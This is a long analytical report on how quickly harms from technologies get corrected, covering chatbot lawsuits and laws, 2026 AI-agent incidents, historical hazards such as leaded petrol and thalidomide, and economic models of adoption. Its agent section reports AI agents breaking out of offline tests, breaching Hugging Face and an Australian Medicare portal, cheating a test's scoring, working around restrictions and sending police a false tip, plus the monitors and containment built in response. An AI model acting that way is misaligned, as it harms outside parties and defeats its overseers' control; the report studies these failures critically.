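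OpenAI made this argument in the Raine case, telling the court in November 2025 that the boy had shown serious risk factors long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if both statements are true, ChatGPT could still have contributed to his death, because referrals are of limited use if the same chatbot continues the harmful conversation.

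Chatbots also help some people. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College, symptoms fell by 51% on average among participants with depression, considerably more than among people on a waiting list. In an earlier survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and staff monitored Therabot closely, so neither result shows that ordinary chatbots are safe for people in crisis. But a chatbot that ended every sad conversation would probably leave some people with no one to talk to. Regulators therefore can't just ask for an old version back, as OpenAI's users could in April 2025.

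### Who could make the companies act

No American agency has to approve a chatbot before it goes on sale. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested their chatbots for harm to children and how they made money from users' attention. The commission issued the orders under its power to study industries, which lets it collect information but not require companies to change their products.

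Private lawsuits against chatbot companies moved faster than those against social media companies had. A chatbot writes its own words, so Section 230, which shields companies from liability for users' posts, is a much weaker defence. Character.AI argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at an early stage of the Setzer case and let most of the case proceed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle that case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

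States imposed some of the missing requirements. California's first companion chatbot law, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Companies must also remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. In September 2026 California added a law named after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits the time children can spend with chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Developers must also assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits.

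OpenAI supported the second law and, like Meta, wants rules that apply to its rivals too.

New York went further on 28 October 2026, when it banned twelve kinds of "unsafe" behaviour by companion chatbots towards under-18s. They include flattery, encouraging secrecy and claiming to have emotions, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). From 1 January 2027 the state can sue violators and seek damages or the shutdown of a chatbot. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* explains that companies will also have to check users' ages, with at least one method that does not require a government identity document. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, warns that several categories are vague and that it may be hard to tell a prohibited reply from an ordinarily responsive one. Praise for a child's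 essay, for example, could be flattery or good tutoring.

### The position in December 2026

By 1 December, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in California, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Florida had sued in June, British Columbia in September and the eight states in October. The states rely on consumer protection laws and argue mainly that OpenAI made false claims about safety. That may be easier to prove than a claim that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

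Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Forty attorneys general told the court that the company's restrictions on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) reports that state officials also objected to the sale of private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

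An investment firm's newly formed company won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or data and is committed to maintaining the platform's safety standards. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

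## AI agents acting outside their instructions in 2026: how long discovery and disclosure took

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by acting on computers, for instance by running programs or filling in web forms. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly entered or interfered with systems that nobody had asked them to touch, mostly while the companies were training or testing them. These incidents were easier to attribute than the chatbot cases, because the companies kept logs of what their agents did. The agents usually acted within minutes or hours, but people often took weeks or months to notice, understand or report what had happened.

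| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | When it told others | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Early signs in late May, alerts from 27 June | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | The Australian government on 10 September | Australian staff were securing the portal by 14 September |
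| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before disclosure, according to Reuters | 5 September | OpenAI promised a disclosure policy |
| Anthropic models attack real systems | During pre-release tests | In a later review of test records | 30 July | Software that blocks such actions |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | July | Within about two months | Police after about two months, the public in October | Anthropic cut its internal tests off from the live internet |

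### Hugging Face: seven weeks of warnings

In July OpenAI gave a hard test of hacking ability to GPT-5.6 Sol and to a research model it never meant to release. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full skill, and it intended the agents to work separately and offline. Instead they shared notes on an improvised message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

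An internal team at OpenAI had already noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. OpenAI's technical report says responders correctly traced the activity to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after agents had knocked an internal software service offline, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service. The company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

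Detection had therefore begun about seven weeks before OpenAI stopped the test. The company owned the computers and could turn them off without a regulator's permission. The slow step was getting the warning from people who had seen the message board to leaders who understood it and could act on it.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Three days later another alarm went off at OpenAI, and responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after that. In the meantime agents gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's servers. On 20 July the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public the next day, which was quick, though Hugging Face's announcement had made it hard to stay silent. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, but found and shut down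 one more version from the same family on 29 July.

OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because engineers improved the software using what they learned from the incident. Fortune (2026) also cites research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real aims.

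OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research work at its offices for six days. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. About 1,200 agents used the message board. Roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

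The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the missed warning in late May. The independent evidence is strongest on what the agents did, while the explanation of why people responded so slowly comes mostly from OpenAI. METR has since asked for outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers defying users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

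### Medicare: 84 days before Australia knew

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that this happened between about four and five in the morning, Australian time. The agent took some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

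OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice that its agent had got into a Medicare portal in June. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and test runs. The company then waited 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

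Detection took longest, but the 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew throughout that a government server had a weakness other attackers might find, and the agency that could fix it did not know. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account. That is a good reason to delay a full report but not a warning, and OpenAI conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

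Australian officials were already paying attention to this kind of risk when the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face incident on 24 July. An OpenAI agent had breached the Medicare portal five weeks before the notice, but the government did not learn of the breach until almost seven weeks after the notice.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September, as Smalley and Greig report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). OpenAI apologised five days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly". It also accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence for developers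 who take no reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that he did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. If that was the reason, Australian authorities had no mandate to prosecute the breach.

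### The German wiki and OpenAI's 19 cases

Another group of OpenAI agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. OpenAI accepted that the public needed to know more about such incidents (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

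Disclosure was the slow step here. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI had classified the episode as another example of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It had handled the Hugging Face episode as a security incident, for which there was an established response procedure. But a website's operators need to know that agents have taken it over, however the developer classifies the incident.

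By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Most dated from May or June, so the public learned of many of them months later. Outsiders can use the list to look for patterns across cases that would seem trivial individually. But OpenAI chose which cases to include, and readers can't tell from the count how many are missing.

### Anthropic's tests and the false tip

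On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A wider search of 481 million transcripts later found a fourth incident. All four occurred in tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic told the affected parties, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

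These cases differ from OpenAI's because Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models then attacked real targets, including a company's website. People caused both the error and the delay in finding it. A simple check of whether the tests were online could have revealed the error without any advance in AI safety research.

In October Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on other real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, so it probably did little damage. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

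### What the companies changed

In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, during which it moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It also changed its alarm rule so that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

That rule addresses the weakest point in the Hugging Face response. In June the run continued because nobody had judged it dangerous enough to stop. Under the new rule, a run stops unless somebody can give an innocent explanation for the alarm, which reverses the Kehoe rule that kept leaded petrol on sale. But the new rule's effect depends heavily on what responders count as a false alarm. Even a team that correctly identifies the source of the activity, as the June responders did, might decide that strange behaviour in a hacking test is just part of the test.

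The August changes did not prevent another lapse, in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November, sets out the controls that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers around it. A central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

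A 35-second halt would have helped on 19 July, when agents extended their access in the hours after the alarm. It would have made no difference in late May or on 27 June, because nobody gave an order to stop. The reviews are more relevant to those failures, if the reviewers hear about incidents like the one in May.

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. After the July disclosures it had also built software that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes this as happening in real time, so containment no longer has to wait for someone to read a log. The software can still miss behaviour its designers did not anticipate, such as a model filling in a form on a police website, which may not look like an escape attempt.

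### The research exemption in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the companies' internal tests.

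The argument is strongest for OpenAI's research model, which the company never intended to sell. It is weaker for a model already on the market, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, because its testing no longer comes before release. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned trial to gather data. An accidental break-in fits that definition poorly, though a regulator could argue that a test became real-world testing when agents started attacking outside companies.

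Lawmakers had a sensible reason for the exemption, which lets researchers experiment without first meeting all the rules for a finished product. The wording suits experiments that affect nobody until their results go on sale, but these tests affected people before then. Even if the exemption were read narrowly, the Act would leave a gap, because it reserves "serious incident" for grave consequences such as deaths or major damage to property, and the false tip in Philadelphia would hardly qualify. Other European laws, including those on computer crime and data protection, still apply to research.

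By mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they tested and contained their models. On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Those investigations could force an official answer on the exemption, about half a year after agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Would slower development have shortened the delays?

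Amodei has used these incidents to argue for pacing AI development. Slower progress would probably have delayed such incidents or made them rarer, since less capable agents could not have broken into Hugging Face. It might also have left staff less stretched. OpenAI was investigating the Medicare breach and dealing with the Hugging Face incident in the same weeks, and Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders kept the wiki episode quiet during that work. The August pause freed people to strengthen security because managers assigned them to do so.

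But a shortage of time did not cause most of the delays. OpenAI had seven weeks to stop the test after the message board was first seen, and it had not switched on monitoring software it already owned. Anthropic could have checked its partner's internet connection before the first test. Slower development might have given both companies more opportunities to take these steps without giving them a stronger reason to do so.

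Disclosing a breach takes even less time. Once OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach, it could have written a short warning to Services Australia in minutes. If the company had been developing models at half the speed, it could still have waited 29 days to send one.

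## What separated fast correction from slow

Comparing the eight cases gives a rough test of whether slower change leads to correction. If it does, the technologies that spread slowly should have shorter correction lags. Chatbots have two rows because OpenAI dealt with two of their faults at very different speeds.

| Case | Speed of spread | First credible warning | First effective control | Correction lag | What ended the delay |
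|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (Britain) | Decades from the start of mining in 1879 | 1898 | Full ban, 1999 | 101 years | The scale of the deaths, once substitutes existed |
| Tobacco (United States) | About 70 years to reach nearly half of adults | 1950 | No single measure; smoking was at half its 1965 level by about 2005 | About 55 years | Taxes, smoking bans and lawsuits by states |
| Leaded petrol (United States) | About 27 years to reach nearly all petrol | 1922 | Lead limits and unleaded petrol, 1973–75 | Just over 50 years | A new agency with power to act, and catalytic converters |
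| CFCs | Nearly 40 years to reach billions of spray cans a year | 1974 | International limits, 1989 | 15 years | The threat of American rules, then a treaty |
| Social media and teenagers | 14 years to go from 5% to 79% of American adults | Disputed; Facebook staff by 2019 | None with a proven effect | At least 7 years, unfinished | Not yet over |
| Thalidomide (birth defects) | About 4 years | June 1961 | German withdrawal, November 1961 | 5–6 months | A doctor's evidence and a newspaper report |
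| Chatbots: flattering update | 2 days | April 2025 | Return to the earlier version, April 2025 | Days | Users' complaints and an easy reversal |
| Chatbots: distressed users | Under 3 years to reach 800 million people a week | March 2023 | None with a proven effect | Over 3½ years, unfinished | Not yet over |
| AI agents (Hugging Face) | Days | Late May 2026 | OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July | About 7 weeks | A new alarm, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in |

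All three technologies with lags of fifty years or more took decades to spread, while everything with a lag under a year spread within about four years. If slower change led to faster correction, we would expect the opposite.

The table does not show that slow change delays correction. A chatbot launched in 2022 cannot have a fifty-year lag by 2026, so recent technologies would show shorter lags even if correction had not become any faster. The slowest technologies are also among the oldest, and for decades governments had few laws on pollution or product safety to use against them. Asbestos and cigarettes also take decades to make people ill, which would have delayed attribution however fast they spread.

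The lags also depend on the choice of dates. Counting only to Britain's first dust rules in 1931 would shorten the lag for asbestos to 33 years, though those rules left most of the danger in place. Counting to 1990, when American smoking had fallen by two fifths from its 1965 level, would shorten the lag for tobacco to 40 years. Both would still be more than twice the lag for CFCs. The lag for AI agents makes correction look faster than it was, because stopping one test did not prevent another lapse in September.

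Two harms from the same product make a better comparison, because the speed of the product's adoption cannot explain why one was corrected faster than the other. Sales of leaded petrol stopped about six months after the factory deaths of October 1924, but the slow poisoning of the public continued for half a century. Thalidomide stayed on sale for two years after a neurologist asked about nerve damage, but for less than six months after the first warning about birth defects.

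### Seven explanations, from strongest to weakest

None of the likely explanations fits all eight cases. The most useful is whether an authority could act before it had proof, because this helps explain why some slow-acting harms were corrected faster than others. American law let the EPA control CFCs on reasonable suspicion. The agency also limited lead in petrol within about three years of its creation, after nearly fifty years in which sellers could point to the lack of proof. With asbestos and cigarettes, American regulators had overwhelming evidence but no usable power. Thalidomide is the exception, because its maker withdrew it in West Germany even though the country had no effective drug law at the time. Authority also doesn't guarantee fast correction. OpenAI had full control of its own computers in 2026 and still took seven weeks to stop the test.

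Conspicuous victims can also speed correction. Doctors who delivered babies with missing limbs knew at once that something was wrong, whereas they might never have noticed a small rise in a common illness. But the United States banned CFCs in spray cans when nobody could identify a single victim.

Thalidomide also had a short latency, so it cannot show which of the two mattered more. According to David Gee in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013), four to seven cases of very rare conditions were enough to bring prompt regulation of three chemicals. One was DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women and that caused a rare cancer in their daughters years later. Despite this long latency, regulators moved quickly once doctors had found the cancers. A short latency brings the first warning sooner but does not guarantee a response. For example, chatbots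 may harm distressed users within weeks, and that problem remains unsolved.

Substitutes helped the EPA ban CFC sprays under the same Act it had failed to use to ban asbestos. But Britain did not ban asbestos until about twenty years after substitutes existed for most uses. Substitutes also do little good if companies choose not to sell them. According to the European Environment Agency's *Costs, justice and innovation* (2013), the petrochemical industry passed over less harmful alternatives to lead because they were not protected by patents and would have been much less profitable.

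Independent measurement seems more like a requirement for correction than an explanation of its speed. It revealed the ozone hole, but it had also revealed the danger of smoking by 1950, and correction there was still slow.

The ease of reversing a change explains ChatGPT's quick return to its earlier version well, but it doesn't explain the slow correction of leaded petrol, which the Ethyl company withdrew in 1925 and put back on sale the next year.

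The number of producers explains the least about how quickly harms were corrected. Few companies made CFCs, but only one sold the lead additive in its early decades. A single seller is easy to regulate, but it can also dominate the research more easily than a hundred sellers could.

### What time can supply

Some of these conditions can develop with time. The ozone record and the study of British doctors both took decades. Over time, substitutes can also improve, and old equipment wears out. Germany began taxing leaded petrol more heavily than unleaded in 1985, and several other countries did the same. When the European Union banned leaded petrol in 2000, hardly anyone objected. The fifteen years before the ban had made it easier, but the tax had also given drivers a reason to switch in that time.

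But more research can make a decision harder. Scientists studying the collapse of bird populations around North America's Great Lakes found more and more possible causes, according to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001). That weakened the case for restricting any one chemical.

Time cannot give an agency legal power, lower the standard of proof that a court demands, or make a common illness look unusual. In the American tobacco case, delay weakened the FDA's position because the Supreme Court treated decades of weak laws as a reason to deny it authority. Adoption of a product also tends to become harder to reverse as people build factories, habits and careers around it.

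### The "Late lessons" project

A larger set of cases comes from *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the EU's European Environment Agency published in two volumes. For the first volume, in 2001, the agency chose 14 well-known hazards whose effects were understood well enough scientifically to judge how governments had responded. It asked experts on each hazard when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did, what the costs and benefits were, and what others could learn. Many of the experts had taken part in the events, including Joe Farman, who led the discovery of the ozone hole and wrote the chapter on CFCs.

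For the second volume (2013), the European Environment Agency took advice on topics from its scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an international academy of occupational and environmental health. Outside experts reviewed the chapters.

The delay between identifying a problem and acting effectively on it ranged from years to more than a century. In many cases, adequate information existed well before regulators acted. According to *Twelve late lessons*, the lack of monitoring for asbestos, benzene and PCBs presumably reflected an assumption that evidence of any harm would appear by itself, "in good time for corrective action". Many arguments for slowing AI rest on a very similar assumption.

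Years can pass without anyone collecting the evidence that people are waiting for, as happened with mad cow disease, or BSE. British officials identified the disease in 1986. Researchers began testing whether cows passed it to their calves only in 1989, and whether cattle could catch scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, only in 1996. Meanwhile the government kept reassuring the public that there was no evidence of danger.

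An earlier episode suggests that institutions matter more than the passage of time. In the mid-1970s, American and British officials had the same evidence about scrapie and its possible link to a fatal human brain disease, but only the Americans decided to keep infected animals out of human and animal food.

In the preface to the 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency concludes that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. Gee counts only five examples of precautionary action among the project's 34 case studies, and reports that companies in virtually all the cases reviewed for a companion chapter believed it was profitable to carry on. This helps to explain the exceptions in the ranking above. Independent evidence, a substitute or a single producer did little good when the people who could stop the harm expected to lose by doing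 so.

But the project has a serious selection problem, which its editors partly acknowledged. Every case in the 2001 volume was a "false negative", a real danger that governments and others had once regarded as harmless. Such a collection will naturally be full of late responses, and it cannot show how often governments ignore good warnings. R. L. Maynard, who reviewed the European Environment Agency's first volume, agreed that some warnings had clearly deserved more attention but found other cases "a little less clear". This problem affects the scrapie comparison less, because choosing a hazard that proved real does not explain why two governments treated the same evidence differently.

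### How often are warnings wrong?

For the 2001 volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but none held up well enough to include. In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner's chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Lessons from health hazards* confirmed only four of 88 alleged false alarms. The other 84 fell into these groups:

- 28 were real risks.
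- 32 remained uncertain or disputed.
- 11 were alarms that had led to no regulation.
- 7 looked harmless only because critics had considered too few of the possible dangers.
- 6 involved a trade-off, where reducing one risk could increase another.

The alleged false alarms included the destruction of the ozone layer and lung cancer from other people's smoke.

The four genuine false alarms still did harm. In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. It stopped after vaccinating about 40 million people, when reports linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disease. Mistaken caution can also last. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 after worrying animal studies, and did not allow irradiated spices until 1983, a delay as long as the correction lag for CFCs.

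The count of four out of 88 first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The researchers started from complaints rather than from a list of regulations, so the count is not an error rate for regulation. Cox replied in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that their criteria could label even nonexistent risks as real, for instance by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious estimate as the true figure. He has a point, since their list of real risks includes monosodium glutamate, a common flavour enhancer.

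The definition also leaves out false alarms that do damage without leading to regulation, a criticism made by the Scientific Alliance, a campaign group, in an article published by the Cambridge Network. Under the chapter's definition, the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was not a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. But vaccination rates in Britain fell because parents believed the warning.

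Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a fairer sample of 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, which an earlier researcher had listed because they were controversial, whether or not the danger proved real. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. A government that banned something after every well-publicised warning would therefore often have been wrong. Warnings based on ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were more often right than those from officials or campaigners.

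One way to correct harms faster is to require less proof when a mistaken restriction would do little harm. Austin Bradford Hill, who ran the British smoking studies with Richard Doll, proposed this in 1965. In the summary given by Gee (2012) in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings about Environment & Health Hazards*, "relatively slight evidence" would justify banning a pill for pregnant women, while restrictions on smoking or diet would need very strong evidence. This rule would have led to the quick withdrawal of thalidomide. It would also have allowed some hesitation about restricting cigarettes in 1950, but not in 1965, when the evidence met even the higher standard.

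### Would slower spread still have helped?

There is still a good argument for slowness, even if nearly all of this is right. Independent science took years to build, and no law could have produced thirty years of data on smokers in five. The 2001 preface describes long-latency harms as "pipelines", because the damage continues for decades after exposure ends. When a technology spreads more slowly, fewer people are exposed before the correction, even if the correction comes no sooner.

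Slower adoption would have reduced the harm done before correction, which would have mattered a great deal for asbestos and CFCs. But most of the long lags in the table consist of years after a credible warning. Industries used those years too. Tobacco companies used them to spread doubt, and the makers of leaded petrol used them to control the research.

Delay also made alternatives harder to adopt. Asbestos makers did not pay most of the costs of the disease it caused, so asbestos stayed cheap and better substitutes took longer to reach the market. In New Zealand, a refinery expansion during the delay in switching to unleaded petrol made the switch harder.

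Governments also cannot assume that researchers will use extra time to study safety. Gee's chapter reports that the European Union spent about €28.5 billion in public research funding on nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology over two decades, and that only about 3% of it went to studying their possible hazards. If a slowdown left that split unchanged, most of the research in each extra year would still go into developing the products.

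## Economic models of when delay is worth its cost

How much harm slower adoption prevents depends on what triggers the correction. Suppose the use of a product grows from zero by r units a year, and each unit in use does one unit of harm a year. Total harm by year t is then rt²/2. The table compares growth of one unit a year with growth of half a unit a year.

| What triggers correction | Total harm if r = 1 | Total harm if r = 0.5 |
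|---|---|---|
| 20 years pass | 200 | 100 |
| People notice after 50 units of harm, then take 10 years to act | 200, by year 20 | About 146, by year 24 |
| Nothing, because nobody can act | 200 by year 20, and rising | 200 by year 28, and rising |

If correction always takes 20 years, halving the speed halves the harm. But if people notice only once enough harm has built up, the slower product takes about 14 years to reach that point instead of 10, and slowing down prevents only about a quarter of the harm. Even that gain would disappear if the slower rise made the problem seem less urgent and people then took a little over 14 years to act instead of 10. Total harm would be back at 200, the same as for the faster product. If nobody can act at all, slowing down only postpones the harm.

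The example ignores the product's benefits, which slower adoption also postpones. Several economists have tried to weigh AI's benefits against its harms, and they disagree mainly about how people learn that a technology is harmful.

### If society learns as time passes

The case for going slowly is clearest in Acemoglu and Lensman's model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). Each sector of their economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If so, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

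In this model, people learn by waiting, because the bad news arrives at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

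A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output from switching now exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first. In the paper's example, the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back. If the new technology's productivity grows by 2.6% a year and the old one's by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. Under the paper's formula, only about 3% of sectors should have switched after 20 years, 29% after 30 and 78% after 40.

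If the new technology's productivity grows by 3.8% a year instead, adoption should be even slower, taking almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman get this surprising result partly because they assume that a more capable technology also does more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also makes distant benefits larger, so a short delay gives up little by comparison. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

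Companies would adopt the technology too early if they bore only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, since a use that harms society can be very profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use more heavily in sectors where companies ignore more of the harm, or delaying use in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

They warn that the right values for their model are hugely uncertain, so 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts. For the question of correction, a more serious limitation is the model's assumption that everyone recognises a disaster as soon as it happens and that every sector that can abandon the technology does so at once. This leaves no time for detecting harm, attributing it to the technology or obtaining the legal authority to act. A year without reported harm is also reassuring only if somebody would have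 noticed the harm. Emery Hayhurst overlooked this in 1925 when he drew comfort from two years without reports of illness from leaded petrol.

### If society learns from use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a Marginal Revolution blog post about an early draft of the paper, points out that early adoption may itself help people learn, especially if it is selective, and that rival nations also strengthen the case for going faster.

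Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, models learning by doing in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025). He concludes that being able to discover harms only through real-world use generally favours faster adoption, particularly if society can reverse it.

His model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period but also does damage d if the technology is harmful, and d is larger than b. Nobody knows at the start whether it is harmful. The more widely people use it in the first period, the more likely they are to find out, and full adoption is certain to reveal any harm.

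Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, the chance of harm is 30%, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. In the first period, full adoption is worth 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.2 on average. On that basis it looks like a bad bet. But by the second period society knows the truth. There is a 70% chance that the technology is harmless and people go on using it, and otherwise they drop it. Full adoption is therefore worth:

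−0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.43

The alternative is to wait one period while researchers study the technology without wider use, which Gans calls "lab learning". The researchers have a chance λ of discovering a harm if one exists. If society then adopts the technology unless they have found a harm, waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.9λ − 0.2). If that value is negative, never adopting is better, since it is worth 0.

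| Chance that waiting reveals a real harm | Value of waiting | Best choice if adoption is reversible | Best choice if it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Adopt now | Never adopt |
| 25% | 0.02 | Adopt now | Wait |
| 50% | 0.23 | Adopt now | Wait |
| 75% | 0.43 | Adopt now, but only just | Wait |
| 100% | 0.63 | Wait | Wait |

If society can reverse adoption, waiting is better only when it has more than about a 75% chance of revealing a real harm. If society cannot reverse it, the first users of a harmful technology are stuck with it in the second period too, and full adoption is worth −0.38. Waiting is then worthwhile when the chance of revealing a real harm is above about 22%. Below that, society would learn too little from the research to justify adopting the technology later.

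Starting small does not make irreversible adoption worthwhile in this example, since even the best partial adoption has a value of about −0.07. Gans nevertheless recommends some early adoption at these values in Proposition 2 of the January 2024 draft of the article.

Proposition 1 in the draft also appears to contain a sign error. It gives the highest chance of harm at which reversible adoption is still worthwhile as (1+δ)b/(d−δb), where δ is the weight on the second period, or 61% in this example. The draft's own algebra gives (1+δ)b/(d+δb), or 39%. A regulator who used the printed formula would adopt a technology with a 50% chance of harm and lose 0.55 on average. The main argument still holds, because 39% is above the 25% limit that would apply without any learning.

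The assumption that full use reveals a real harm within one period matters more. If full use revealed the harm only with probability p, full adoption would be worth 0.81p − 0.38, which is better than doing nothing only if p exceeds about 47%. Fast adoption reveals little about a disease that takes decades to appear or that nobody is looking for. Even nearly universal use of leaded petrol did not reveal its slow harm.

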